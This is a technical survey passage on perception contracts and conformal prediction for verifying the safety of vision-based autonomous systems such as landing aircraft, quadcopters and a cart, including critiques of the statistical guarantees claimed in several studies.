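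According to Li and colleagues, the search eventually succeeds if the system is stable in the nominal environment. This guarantee is weak, because the domain may by then have shrunk to little more than a single lighting condition. The domain also covers only the conditions that someone chose to vary, so if the parameters are light and snow, the proof doesn't extend to a lorry parked on the runway.

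### Automated landing

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that approaches a runway at 10 m/s along a 3° slope, starting 2.3 km away and 120 m up. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a classical geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft must stay less than 3.6 m from the reference path. V is half the squared position error plus a non-negative term for the orientation, so V ≤ 3.6²/2 = 6.48 guarantees that the aircraft meets this requirement.

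In images from the robot simulator Gazebo, the ambient light intensity ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 and the sun angle from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. In Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, the light ranged from 0.6 to 1 and the snow level from 0 to 0.4. The algorithm found a domain and a matching contract for each set of images. The domains are not convex, so an unacceptable condition can lie between two acceptable ones.

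Convergence alone doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will correct its course before it reaches the runway after 230 seconds. Li and colleagues set W to 0.001 outside the target, so the condition guarantees only that V falls by 0.23 in that time, enough to reduce a deviation of 3.66 m to 3.6 m. The real aircraft presumably corrects its course much faster, but proving that it does so in time requires a larger W or another argument.

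An earlier version of the method, in *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), states the requirement for the same approach as a sequence of shrinking boxes, one for each time, and computes reachable sets under the contract. If every reachable set lies inside its box, the search ends. If a set lies entirely outside its box, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If a set is partly outside, the algorithm splits the set of starting states and shrinks the range of environments.

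With the Gazebo images, this search needed 12 refinements. It removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region where the ambient light was close to normal but the sun was at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare washed out the runway. At the same sun angles, the detector worked well in dimmer ambient light, between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer who specified the domain as a range for each parameter would probably have missed both effects.

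The 2023 study also applied the method to a drone flying through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulator under varied fog and lighting. After 23 refinements, the search ended with a small region around clear, bright conditions.

| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the samples used for fitting | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated runs in the domain | 98.6% | 93.6% |
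| Runs in the domain that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Runs in removed conditions that violated it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

Two of the ten landings in removed conditions were safe, so the removed region includes conditions that are unproven rather than unsafe. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead of a contract, and all 30 simulated landings from those positions violated the requirement.

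### How much the samples establish

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Let p be the true conformance of a contract, the probability that an estimate drawn from D falls inside it, and let p̂ be the share observed in n independent samples. The inequality gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). For δ = ε = 0.01, ln 100 is about 4.605 and 2ε² is 0.0002, so n is about 23,000. With that many samples, the observed conformance overstates the true value by less than one percentage point, with 99% confidence. Halving ε quadruples n, whereas reducing δ tenfold, to 0.001, only raises n to about 34,500. Li and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 for the aircraft in 2023 and rounded n up to 40,000.

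This result falls short of the definition of a contract, which requires conformance for every state and every environment in the domain, while sampling gives only a probability under D. Li and colleagues nevertheless state as a theorem that the output of their 2025 algorithm is a Lyapunov perception contract. Under their definition, this follows only if one assumes full conformance, because a ball that holds 90% of the estimates doesn't satisfy the definition. The corresponding 2023 theorem is more carefully stated and covers only correctness.

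A detector can have 90% conformance and still be wrong in every image taken in a tenth of the lighting conditions. It can also violate the contract many times in a single run. In the 30 simulated landings of 2023, 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. The safety proof doesn't apply to a landing with even one such estimate. All 30 landings met the requirement anyway, and 29 stayed inside the computed reachable sets, so most of the violations were evidently harmless in simulation, though the proof doesn't guarantee this.

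A second gap is that Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a contract fixed before the test samples are drawn. Both versions of the algorithm fit the centre and the radius to the n samples and then measure p̂ on the same samples. The contract therefore depends on the data used to test it, and the stated guarantee doesn't follow.

In an extreme case, the contract could be a lookup table that contains the detector's exact output at each sampled state and nothing at any other state. Its observed conformance would be 100% for any n, but its true conformance would be essentially zero. A smooth regression with few parameters can't memorise the samples this way, so with 40,000 samples its true conformance is probably close to the observed one. The 98.6% measured on fresh estimates also suggests this, although those estimates came from simulated flights and not from D.

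Li and colleagues could easily have fixed this by fitting the contract to 5,000 of their 40,000 samples and testing it on the other 35,000. The inequality would then have applied. Conformal methods use a similar split. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a misleading test. The first attempt and 12 refinements produce 13 contracts, and if each test has a 0.1% chance of misleading, the chance that at least one does is up to 1.3%. In a separate check of how contracts change under refinement, the 2023 study drew 80,000 samples once and then deleted the conditions where the detector had done badly. This inflates the measured conformance in the remaining conditions, because some of them look good only by luck.

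### From the estimate back to the state

During operation the controller has only the estimate, so it needs a map in the opposite direction to M, from an estimate to the possible true states. The inverse contract, or preimage, of M is

M⁻¹(x̂) = {x : x̂ ∈ M(x)}.

If the detector conforms to M, the preimage M⁻¹(x̂) of its estimate x̂ always contains the true state. Let x be the true state, e an environment in the domain, and x̂ = h(g(x, e)) the resulting estimate. Conformance means that x̂ ∈ M(x), which is equivalent to x ∈ M⁻¹(x̂) by the definition of the preimage.

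For example, suppose the cart's detector is never off by more than 0.2 m plus a tenth of the true distance. If it returns 10.5 m, the true distance lies between (10.5 − 0.2)/1.1 and (10.5 + 0.2)/0.9, or about 9.4 to 11.9 m. A cautious controller acts on 9.4 m and stops the cart. Under the much looser contract "d ≥ 7 or d̂ ≤ 10", the preimage of a 10.5 m estimate is every distance of at least 7 m. An estimate of 9 m rules out no distance, because it always satisfies d̂ ≤ 10. A contract built to prove safety offline may therefore be a poor basis for an inverse contract.

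The direction also matters when conformance is only probable. The statements x̂ ∈ M(x) and x ∈ M⁻¹(x̂) are equivalent, so they have the same probability over all cases. But coverage given the state (the probability that they hold for a particular x) can be very different from coverage given the output (the probability that they hold for a particular x̂).

In an invented example, 1,000 pictures are taken 6 m from the wall and 10 are taken at 12 m, and the contract allows errors of up to 1 m. At 6 m the detector returns 6 m for 990 pictures and 12 m for the other 10. At 12 m it is always right. Coverage given the state is therefore 99% at 6 m and 100% at 12 m. But the detector returned 12 m for 20 pictures, and in 10 of them the wall was 6 m away, so coverage is only 50% given the output "12 m", which is the output that makes the cart move. Coverage given the output depends on how often the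 system visits each state, so it can change with the controller or the route even if the detector stays the same.

### A quadcopter that measures again

An inverse contract can be learned directly, without constructing M first. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) did this for a quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. The quadcopter got its own position from a motion-capture system that was not synchronised with the camera, and the delay caused most of the error in the pad's estimated position.

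Their inverse contract is a small neural network that takes the quadcopter's state and the estimated position of the pad, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. The training loss penalises both ellipsoids that miss the true position and large volumes, because a very large ellipsoid would always contain the position without usefully narrowing it down. The error of the inverse contract is the probability of a miss over the joint distribution of states, true positions and estimates. Because this is an average, it can be low even if the ellipsoid is usually wrong for a particular estimate.

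Sun and colleagues prove a bound on this error that accounts for fitting and testing on the same data. It contains the training loss, a sampling term, and the term (12L/α)·√(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters, N is the number of examples, α is a constant in the loss, and L measures how sensitive the result is to changes in the parameters. This last term grows with the model's flexibility and would be large for a lookup table. But even for their own network, which has roughly 11,000 parameters and was trained on 5,000 examples, the term is about 18L/α. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if L is smaller than about α/18.

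The better evidence is a separate test flight, in which the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of the measurements. Sun and colleagues report about 300 measurements, which is inconsistent with that rate, because a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%. Even no misses in 300 independent measurements would show with 99% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1.5%.

They then increased the delay by enlarging the camera's image buffer without retraining the network. As the buffer grew from one image to five, the error rose from 0.19% to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. The ellipsoids evidently contained little slack, which makes them useful for landing precisely but also fragile.

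The landing algorithm checks whether the ellipsoid fits into a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm. If it does, the quadcopter flies to the point directly above the ellipsoid's centre, level with the ellipsoid's top, and switches off its motors. Otherwise, it flies towards the ellipsoid, stops at its surface and measures again. If the ellipsoid contains the pad's true position, the motors can stop only within 5 cm of the pad in each horizontal direction and at most 5 cm above it.

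The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials with the learned ellipsoids, but failed in 9 of 10 with a tiny fixed ellipsoid around each estimate. Ten successes are still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. The comparison also slightly favors the inverse contract, because the tiny ellipsoid made the quadcopter rely on its first measurement every time. Requiring it to hover before measuring might have removed much of the error without any learning. Sun and colleagues also note that a new measurement may be no better than the last, so the algorithm doesn't guarantee a landing.

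### Correcting a cruise controller

When the ellipsoid is large, the quadcopter should look again, but a car in traffic has to act at once. The correction method of Miao and colleagues therefore picks the most dangerous state in the inverse contract and has the controller act as if that state were the true one. The paper appeared on arXiv in September 2026, but Miao's master's thesis, *Safe Autonomy*, had already reported its main result, the 73% success rate.

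The method needs a risk function J such that if J(x₁) ≥ J(x₂), every action that keeps the system in the invariant from x₁ also keeps it there from x₂. If the detector conforms, the inverse contract contains the true state x. The method selects the highest-risk state x′ in the intersection of the inverse contract and the invariant, so J(x′) ≥ J(x). The controller is safe with perfect perception, so its action for x′ keeps the system in the invariant from x′. By the property of J, the same action is safe from x.

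Such a function is easy to find for the distance to the vehicle ahead, because braking that is hard enough at 8 m is also hard enough at 10 m. Finding one for steering is harder. Suppose the lane extends 1.75 m to each side of its centre, and the inverse contract contains one state 1 m to the left of the centre and another 0.9 m to the right. If risk is the distance from the centre, the state on the left is riskier, and a command that moves the car 1 m to the right is ideal there. But if the car is actually 0.9 m to the right, that command takes it out of its lane. Miao and colleagues measure risk by closeness to the unsafe states, with weights they tuned by trial and error. This may work well in practice, but it doesn't establish the property that the proof needs.

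A Bayesian neural network learned the inverse contract from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. Its weights are random, so repeated queries with the same estimate give a spread of possible states. On test data, the spread contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The experiment combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The nine clear-weather scenarios were safe with and without the correction. The other 45 are the unsafe scenarios described earlier, and the correction made 33 of them safe. Its success depended strongly on the controller. It succeeded in all 15 unsafe scenarios with a simple kinematic steering rule, in 12 of 15 with the Stanley controller, which steers by heading and distance from the path, and in only 6 of 15 with pure pursuit, which steers towards a point further ahead. The tracks, weather and detector were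 the same for all three controllers, so each controller presumably took the car into different states, and the inverse contract was reliable in only some of them.

Caution slowed the car only slightly. In the 33 corrected scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, and at most 5.2% longer. This measure is rather insensitive, however, because a car can swerve or brake needlessly for a moment without losing much time over a whole track.

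### Scenes with known geometry

Miao and colleagues concede that any inverse contract learned from data may fail to contain the true state. Proving conformance requires a formula for the camera, which exists when the scene's geometry is known. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use such a formula for flat objects with standard shapes, such as stop signs and runway markings. They describe the object as a set of polygons and use the equations of a pinhole camera, with no learned parameters, to compute which pixels the object fills from a given pose (the camera's position and orientation). They train a neural network on the computed images to recover the pose, then test it at every point of a regular grid of poses.

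The proof extends the result from the grid to all the poses in between. Let η be the largest distance from any pose to the nearest grid point, and let ε now be the largest error on the grid. Let L₁ bound how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ how fast the network's output changes with the image. For a pose that lies between grid points, the error has three parts. The pose is at most η from the grid point, the network's error at the grid point is at most ε, and the network's outputs for the two images differ by at most L₁L₂η. The total is η(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε. Pixels complicate this, since nearby poses can produce identical images. Santa Cruz and colleagues require that all poses with the same image lie within a distance δ of one another, and their bound is

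error ≤ (η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

The argument resembles that of Dean and colleagues, who also extended an error bound from known points to their surroundings. They had to assume how fast the error changes, but here the camera's geometry makes it possible to calculate a limit on that rate. The resulting contract works in both directions, because the estimate lies within a fixed distance of the true pose and the true pose therefore lies within the same distance of the estimate. Tightening the bound requires a finer grid of test images, and because a pose has six dimensions, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of images by 64.

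The guarantee holds only if the whole object is visible, the pose lies in a bounded region, and the image is black and white. The real image may differ from the computed one only by a limited amount of pixel noise. If other objects are in view, a further certified stage has to find the target first. In tests with an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the errors for a traffic sign stayed within the certified bound.

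Other methods include the camera's geometry in a proof about the whole control loop. Mitra and colleagues describe NNLander-VeriF, a verifier for aircraft landing that expresses the pinhole camera as a neural network and joins it to the network that flies the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's state as input instead of an image, and a standard network verifier can analyse it. The camera model is valid for only one runway, so each runway needs its own model.

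Another method divides space into regions from which the camera records exactly the same image. The network then has to run only once per region, but there can be as many regions as there are possible images. The analysis took about an hour for a synthetic road scene with up to 800 triangle edges. A later version groups similar images and scales much better.

These proofs cover every state in their range, which sampling can't do, but they assume that real images match the geometric model closely enough. That assumption is untested. It can be checked by comparing photographs with computed images, but snow on the runway markings, one of the conditions in the landing study, could easily change pixels by more than the permitted noise.

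## Conformal prediction: bounding detector error without a model of its distribution

Li and colleagues fitted their contract and measured its conformance on the same samples, so their stated guarantee didn't follow. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem by dividing the labelled data into two parts. Engineers train the detector on one part and use its errors on the other to set a limit that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, dates the general method to 1999 and the split version to 2002.

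### Calibrating the cart's detector

A calibration set consists of labelled examples that engineers keep out of training and use to measure the detector's errors. For the cart, suppose they take one camera frame from a random step of each of 99 independent runs and measure the true distance for each frame with a tape. They use only one frame per run because consecutive frames show almost the same scene and tend to have similar errors.

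A nonconformity score is a number that says how badly a prediction fits the true value. The simplest choice here is the absolute error |d̂ − d|. Given n calibration examples and an error level α, the method works as follows:

1. It computes the n scores and sorts them from smallest to largest.
2. It computes k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
3. It takes the k-th smallest score as the bound q, or sets q = ∞ if k is greater than n.
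4. For a new image, it returns a prediction set, which contains every distance whose score would be at most q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k = 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 m and the detector returns 10.5 m for a new image, the prediction set runs from 9.3 to 11.7 m.

### The theorem and its proof

Coverage is the probability that a bound or prediction set contains the true value. The split conformal theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α under one assumption, exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in every order. In symbols, if the calibration scores s₁, …, sₙ and the score sₙ₊₁ of a new example are exchangeable, then

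P(sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof depends only on the rank of the new score among all n + 1 scores. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. Exchangeability makes every order of the scores equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at most q exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, that is, when its rank is at most k. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. If some scores are equal, breaking ties at random keeps the rank uniform. A rank of at most k still implies sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, so ties can only increase the coverage.

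For the cart, a new error is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, and it stays within the bound at 95 of them. If there are no ties, coverage is therefore exactly 95%, and in general it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1), so the method is only slightly conservative.

The argument uses no information about the network, the images or the shape of the error distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) stresses that the theorem holds for small samples and even for a very bad model. For example, a detector that always returns 11 m still gets a valid bound, but the bound is too wide to be useful.

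The bound q is finite only if k ≤ n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. For α = 0.05 this means at least 19 examples, and with exactly 19 the bound is the largest error among them. An engineer who wants an error level of one in a million needs at least 999,999 labelled examples to get a finite bound.

### Choosing the score

Any score gives valid coverage, but a poor one gives wide prediction sets. With the absolute error, the interval has the same width at every distance, so for a detector that is accurate to 0.2 m near the wall and to 4 m at 50 m, it is wider than necessary near the wall. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a scaled score, |d̂ − d|/σ, where σ is a prediction of the typical error for the image, perhaps from a second network. The interval becomes d̂ ± q·σ, so it is narrow where the predicted error is small. If σ is a poor prediction, the intervals are wider than necessary, but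 the coverage is still at least 1 − α.

Another option, conformalised quantile regression, starts with estimated lower and upper limits for the true distance. Calibration then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount. The resulting interval can extend further on one side of d̂ than on the other. For the cart, the signed error d̂ − d is an even simpler score, because only overestimates can break its contract.

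### What exchangeability requires

Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but some dependent draws are too. If an engineer picks frames at random from a finite archive without replacement, each pick changes what is left for the next, yet every order is equally likely. Frames that share weather can also be exchangeable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a whole day is foggy or clear, and the engineer takes all 99 calibration frames and the new frame independently on that day. The frames depend on one another through the weather, but every order is still equally likely. If the new frame comes from a different day, the 100 frames are no longer exchangeable, because the first 99 share their weather and the last may not.

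The detector also has to treat calibration frames and new frames alike. If the network has trained on the calibration frames, it may have memorised their distances, which would make its errors on them smaller than on new images and the bound too low. The same thing happens less obviously when an engineer adjusts the network to reduce the calibration errors and computes the bound again from the same frames. An older variant, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the model for every candidate value of the new label. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues avoid it for that reason in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024).

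### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The 95% in the theorem is *marginal* coverage, an average over both calibration sets and new frames. But the engineer has only one calibration set. If it happens to contain mostly easy images, q will be too small for as long as the detector is in use.

*Calibration-conditional* coverage is the probability that a new error stays within the particular q that the engineer has computed. Its distribution is known exactly if the errors are independent and continuous. For each calibration error, the probability that a new error would be smaller is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of q is the 95th smallest of 99 such probabilities, so it has a Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. There is therefore a 44% chance that the coverage of the computed q is below 95%, and a 2.5%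 chance that it is below 90%. With 999 frames and the 950th smallest error, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

Vovk turns this into a guarantee with two probabilities, one over the new frame and one over the draw of the calibration set. With 95% confidence over that draw, the 95th smallest of 99 errors covers at least about 91% of new frames. Guaranteeing at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence requires the 98th smallest error, which gives about 96% confidence.

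*Learn then Bet* (2026) notes that this guarantee needs independence, not just exchangeability. Suppose an archive holds 100 frames whose errors all differ, and an engineer calibrates on 99 of them, picked at random, and tests on the last one. Marginal coverage is exactly 95%. But choosing the 99 calibration frames also determines the test frame, whose error is either within the bound or not. Coverage given the calibration set is therefore 100% for 95 of the 100 possible calibration sets and zero for the other five.

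### Coverage at a particular state

Marginal coverage doesn't guarantee that a bound covers 95% of errors at every distance from the wall, which a safety engineer would prefer. Suppose the wall is 5 to 7 m away in 2% of frames, and the detector overestimates the distance by 5.5 m in all of them but is never off by more than 1.2 m in the others. Marginal coverage is still at least 95%. But about 95% of calibration sets contain at most four of these frames, so q is at most 1.2 m. Coverage between 5 and 7 m is then zero, and the cart crosses its limit every time it takes a picture there. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which predictions with 95% coverage overall are wrong for every patient under 25.

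More careful calibration can't fully solve this problem. Vovk proves a version of a result by Lei and Wasserman about any method that predicts a range for one variable from another. Suppose the method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input x, for every possible distribution of the data. Then at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly, the predicted range is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α.

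For the cart, let x be the true distance and let the method predict the estimate d̂, as the map M of a perception contract does. Assume that the 99 calibration frames will almost certainly include no distances between 6.000 and 6.001 m. Suppose a second detector behaves identically everywhere else, but its estimates at those distances are spread evenly over a million metres. The calibration data are almost certainly the same for both detectors, so the method gives the same range for both. To cover 95% of the second detector's estimates there, that range has to be about 950,000 m long. The spread could be made as large as we like, so no finite range is long enough.

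Restricting the possible estimates doesn't help much. If the detector can return only 100 values, Vovk's result for finite sets implies that M must contain at least 95 of them on average.

The theorem has an exception for states that recur exactly. If a robot always stops at one of five docking positions, an engineer can calibrate at each position separately. For a continuous state, the engineer can instead choose groups of states in advance and calculate a bound for each group from its own calibration examples. Vovk proves that coverage then holds within each group. The cart's contract restricts estimates only at distances below 7 m, so those distances should form their own group. That group needs at least 19 calibration frames, which takes about 950 random frames if 2% of them show the wall that close. The guarantee within the group is still an average, so the detector could fail at every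 distance between 6.4 and 6.5 m.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could instead guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size without naming the groups in advance. A simple way to get 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population is to aim for 99.5% overall. Misses are then at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. The resulting intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. Much narrower intervals are possible only if the guarantee is restricted to a limited collection of groups. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) mentions a related relaxation that can replace sharp group boundaries with smooth weights. The engineer chooses weighting functions of the input, and the weighted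 errors in coverage must average out to zero.

### Hoeffding's inequality and worst-case bounds

Li and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the error limit to be fixed in advance. In conformal prediction, the user chooses the share of errors to cover and calculates the limit from the data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for the sample in hand, so the fair comparison is with conformal prediction's calibration-conditional coverage.

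Vovk derives such a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality and also from the exact binomial distribution. With 99 frames and 95% confidence, the Hoeffding margin is √(ln 20/198), or about 12.3 percentage points, so the 95th smallest error is guaranteed to cover only about 83% of new frames. The binomial calculation raises this to 91%. The table gives the smallest number of independent frames each method needs to give a finite bound.

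| Coverage | On average over calibration sets | With 95% confidence, exact binomial | With 95% confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 | about 640 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | about 15,200 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

The savings in the third column come from the binomial distribution, not from conformal prediction itself. If the contract is already fixed, an engineer can count how many new frames break it and apply the same binomial calculation. With 2 violations in 99 frames, conformance is at least about 93.8% with 95% confidence. Vovk notes that the conformal guarantee closely resembles this ordinary test on held-out data, which researchers have found surprisingly hard to beat. Conformal prediction is more useful when nobody has fixed a limit yet, because it can choose the limit from the calibration errors without invalidating the guarantee.

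Lindemann and colleagues also discuss the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which has the same margin as Hoeffding's but holds for all limits at once. An engineer may therefore look at the errors before choosing a limit, which Hoeffding's inequality doesn't allow.

A worst-case bound is a stronger claim because it applies to every frame, and no finite sample can establish it without further assumptions. If the detector makes a 50 m error once in 1,000 frames, a random sample of 99 frames has about a 91% chance of containing no such error. Dean and colleagues therefore had to assume that errors change smoothly, and Santa Cruz and colleagues had to assume a camera model. Conformal prediction needs neither assumption, but it doesn't limit how large the errors above its bound can be. If the four largest calibration errors were 50 m each instead of 1.3 m, the 95th smallest error, and so the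 bound, would be the same.

### From a conformal bound to a contract

The pairs (d, d̂) with a score of at most q define a relation between true values and estimates, so a conformal bound has the same form as a perception contract. The conformal theorem guarantees that the detector satisfies this relation with a stated probability. The verifier still has to prove the rest of the system correct.

For the cart, the contract "d ≥ 7 or d̂ ≤ 10" holds whenever the detector overestimates the distance by at most 3 m. Let the score be d̂ − d, and suppose the engineers put the detector into use only if q ≤ 3. An estimate that breaks the contract then has a score above 3, and therefore above q. By the conformal theorem,

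P(q ≤ 3 and the new estimate breaks the contract) ≤ α.

This is weaker than the claim that a detector which passes the test breaks its contract in at most 5% of frames. Suppose a detector breaks the contract in 10% of frames and overestimates by more than 3 m only in those frames. It passes only if at least 95 of the 99 calibration scores are at most 3 m, which happens with probability 2.5%. But when it passes, it still breaks the contract in 10% of frames. The stronger claim requires calibration-conditional coverage. If the engineers use the 98th smallest score instead and it is at most 3 m, they can say with about 96% confidence that at least 95% of new frames satisfy the contract.

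The safety theorem of Astorga and colleagues requires every estimate the real system produces to satisfy the contract. Replacing that premise with a conformal guarantee for a single frame weakens the conclusion. If the cart moves as its model allows, it can leave the invariant d ≥ 5 only at a step where the estimate breaks the contract. At a randomly chosen step of a new run, the probability that the engineers have accepted the detector and the cart crosses this limit is therefore at most 5%. This probability is taken over the choice of calibration set, new run and step. It gives little assurance about a whole run, because the risks from 20 steps at 5% each could add up to 100%. Bounding the risk for a whole run requires a bound that covers all its errors together, calibrated on whole runs.

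Lindemann and colleagues work through a task that depends on only two sensor readings. A simulated robot has to pass within 0.6 units of one location at step 5 and of another at step 15, but it has only noisy measurements of them. The score is the larger of the two measurement errors, and conformal prediction gives a bound q that the score stays within with 95% probability. The planner looks for a path that passes within 0.6 − q of both measured locations. If both errors are at most q, the triangle inequality puts the path within 0.6 of both true locations, so any such path has a 95% chance of success. Because the score is the larger error, a single bound covers both readings and there is no need to add their risks.

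They checked the bound on the measurements by repeating calibration and testing 500 times. Coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples. With 500 repetitions, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so these figures are consistent with 95%.

The same substitution works in reachability analysis. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) models the detector's output as the true quantity plus an error v. A conventional analysis needs a worst-case limit on v. Geng and colleagues object that such limits can require strong assumptions, and that a limit chosen by hand provides no formal guarantee, so they use a conformal limit instead. If it covers all the errors of a run with 95% probability, the computed reachable sets contain every state of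 that run with at least 95% probability.

### The assumption behind "distribution-free"

Statisticians call conformal prediction distribution-free because its coverage guarantee holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. Suppose the cart's detector is usually accurate to a few centimetres but sometimes mistakes a shadow for the wall and is off by 8 m. No bell curve fits such errors, so a limit based on one could be badly wrong. The conformal bound remains valid because its proof uses only the ranks of the errors.

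But the calibration errors and the new errors have to come from the same distribution. Suppose the engineers calibrate in clear air and get a bound of 1.2 m with 95% coverage. In use, 30% of frames are foggy, and only 40% of the errors in fog are within 1.2 m. Overall coverage is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%. The engineers could not detect this drop from the calibration data, however many clear frames they collected.

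The bound remains valid when 30% of the frames in use are foggy if 30% of the calibration frames are foggy too. The fog raises the bound until it covers 95% of errors overall, perhaps 99% in clear air and 86% in fog. The theorem allows the mixture to have a complicated distribution, but it requires the proportions to be the same in calibration and use.

Calibration data can also differ from the data in use while the environment stays the same. An engineer might discard ten calibration frames because the wall was too blurred to label reliably. The detector will receive such frames in use, and its errors on them are probably the largest. Lindemann and colleagues give the more common example of calibration in a simulator, which never matches reality exactly.

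Engineers who have labelled frames from actual use can check the exchangeability assumption with a permutation test, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. They pool the old and new errors, split them at random many times, and count how often the difference in average error is at least as large as the real one. If this is rare, the two sets probably differ. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence, because 20 new frames from a clear week can't show whether the detector's errors have changed in fog.

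## Conformal calibration of safe and unsafe labels

Many safety detectors return a score for a safety predicate instead of a distance or a position, and a threshold turns the score into "safe" or "unsafe". Because a label is either right or wrong, conformal prediction bounds how often a set of labels leaves out the true one, rather than the size of an error.

### Prediction sets with two labels

Suppose the cart's detector returns p, the predicted probability that a picture is unsafe. A common nonconformity score for a label is one minus its predicted probability, so the score is 1 − p for "unsafe" and p for "safe". Calibration on the scores of the true labels gives q as before, and the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q.

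If q = 0.7, a picture with p = 0.9 gets the set {unsafe}, and one with p = 0.1 gets {safe}. A picture with p between 0.3 and 0.7 gets both labels, because the method can't exclude either at the chosen level. The controller should then stop the cart. If its program has no rule for this case, a verifier has to check what happens both when the cart moves and when it stops.

If q = 0.2, a picture with p = 0.5 gets an empty set, because both labels have a score of 0.5. An empty set never contains the true label, so it always counts as an error in the coverage theorem. A verifier that checks whether every label in the set leads to a safe step will pass the step when the set is empty, because there are no labels to check. The verifier should therefore replace an empty set with both labels. This can't invalidate the bound, because adding labels never lowers coverage.

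### Calibrating on hazards alone

If 1% of frames are hazardous, a detector that returns {safe} for every frame has 99% coverage and misses every hazard. Calibration can produce this detector from an uninformative classifier that returns p = 0.01 for every frame. The true label's score is then 0.01 on safe frames and 0.99 on hazardous ones. With 999 calibration frames and a 99% target, k is 990. If at most nine of the calibration frames are hazardous, which happens a little under half the time, q is 0.01 and every new frame gets {safe}. Otherwise q is 0.99 and every new frame gets both labels, so the detector never rules out a hazard. Average coverage exceeds the 99% that the theorem guarantees, but in both cases the output doesn't distinguish hazardous frames from safe ones.

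Engineers can fix this by calibrating separately for each true label, as they can for each group of distances. For hazards, let s = 1 − p, the predicted probability that the frame is safe, so a hazard that looks safe has a high score. The engineers collect 199 hazardous frames and sort their scores. For a 1% target, k = 0.99 × 200 = 198, so q is the 198th smallest score. The detector reports "safe" only when s > q.

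If a new hazard is exchangeable with the other 199, the conformal theorem limits the probability of a missed hazard to 2/200, or 1%. Safe frames don't enter the calculation. With fewer than 99 hazardous frames, q would be infinite and the detector could never report "safe".

The 1% is again an average over calibration sets. If the scores are independent and continuous, the threshold from any one set of 199 hazards has a 41% chance of missing more than 1% of new hazards. The engineers can be 95% confident only that it misses less than about 2.4%.

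When engineers calibrate a threshold on hazards alone, the share of hazards in the calibration data does not have to match the share in use. They can therefore stage hazards in a test hall instead of waiting for them to occur, provided the staged hazards resemble the real ones. They can also calibrate a second threshold on safe frames to limit false alarms.

### Which frames count as hazardous

The hazardous class should contain only frames taken between 5 and 7 m, not every frame taken at 10 m or less, even though the cart's controller is supposed to check whether d > 10 m. For a detector that only returns labels, the contract requires that d ≥ 7 or that the detector report "unsafe". A wrong "safe" can therefore take the cart out of its invariant only in the critical region between 5 and 7 m.

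The wider class weakens the guarantee. Suppose 5% of frames between 5 and 10 m fall in the critical region. A detector that misses 1% of the wider class could then miss 20% of the critical frames, if all its misses are in that region.

The wider class also causes needless stops. A wall at 9.9 m looks almost the same as a wall at 10.1 m, so a threshold that flags nearly every frame at 9.9 m will also stop the cart at 10.1 m. With the critical region as the hazardous class, either label is harmless between 7 and 10 m, so the detector's label can switch anywhere in that 3 m range.

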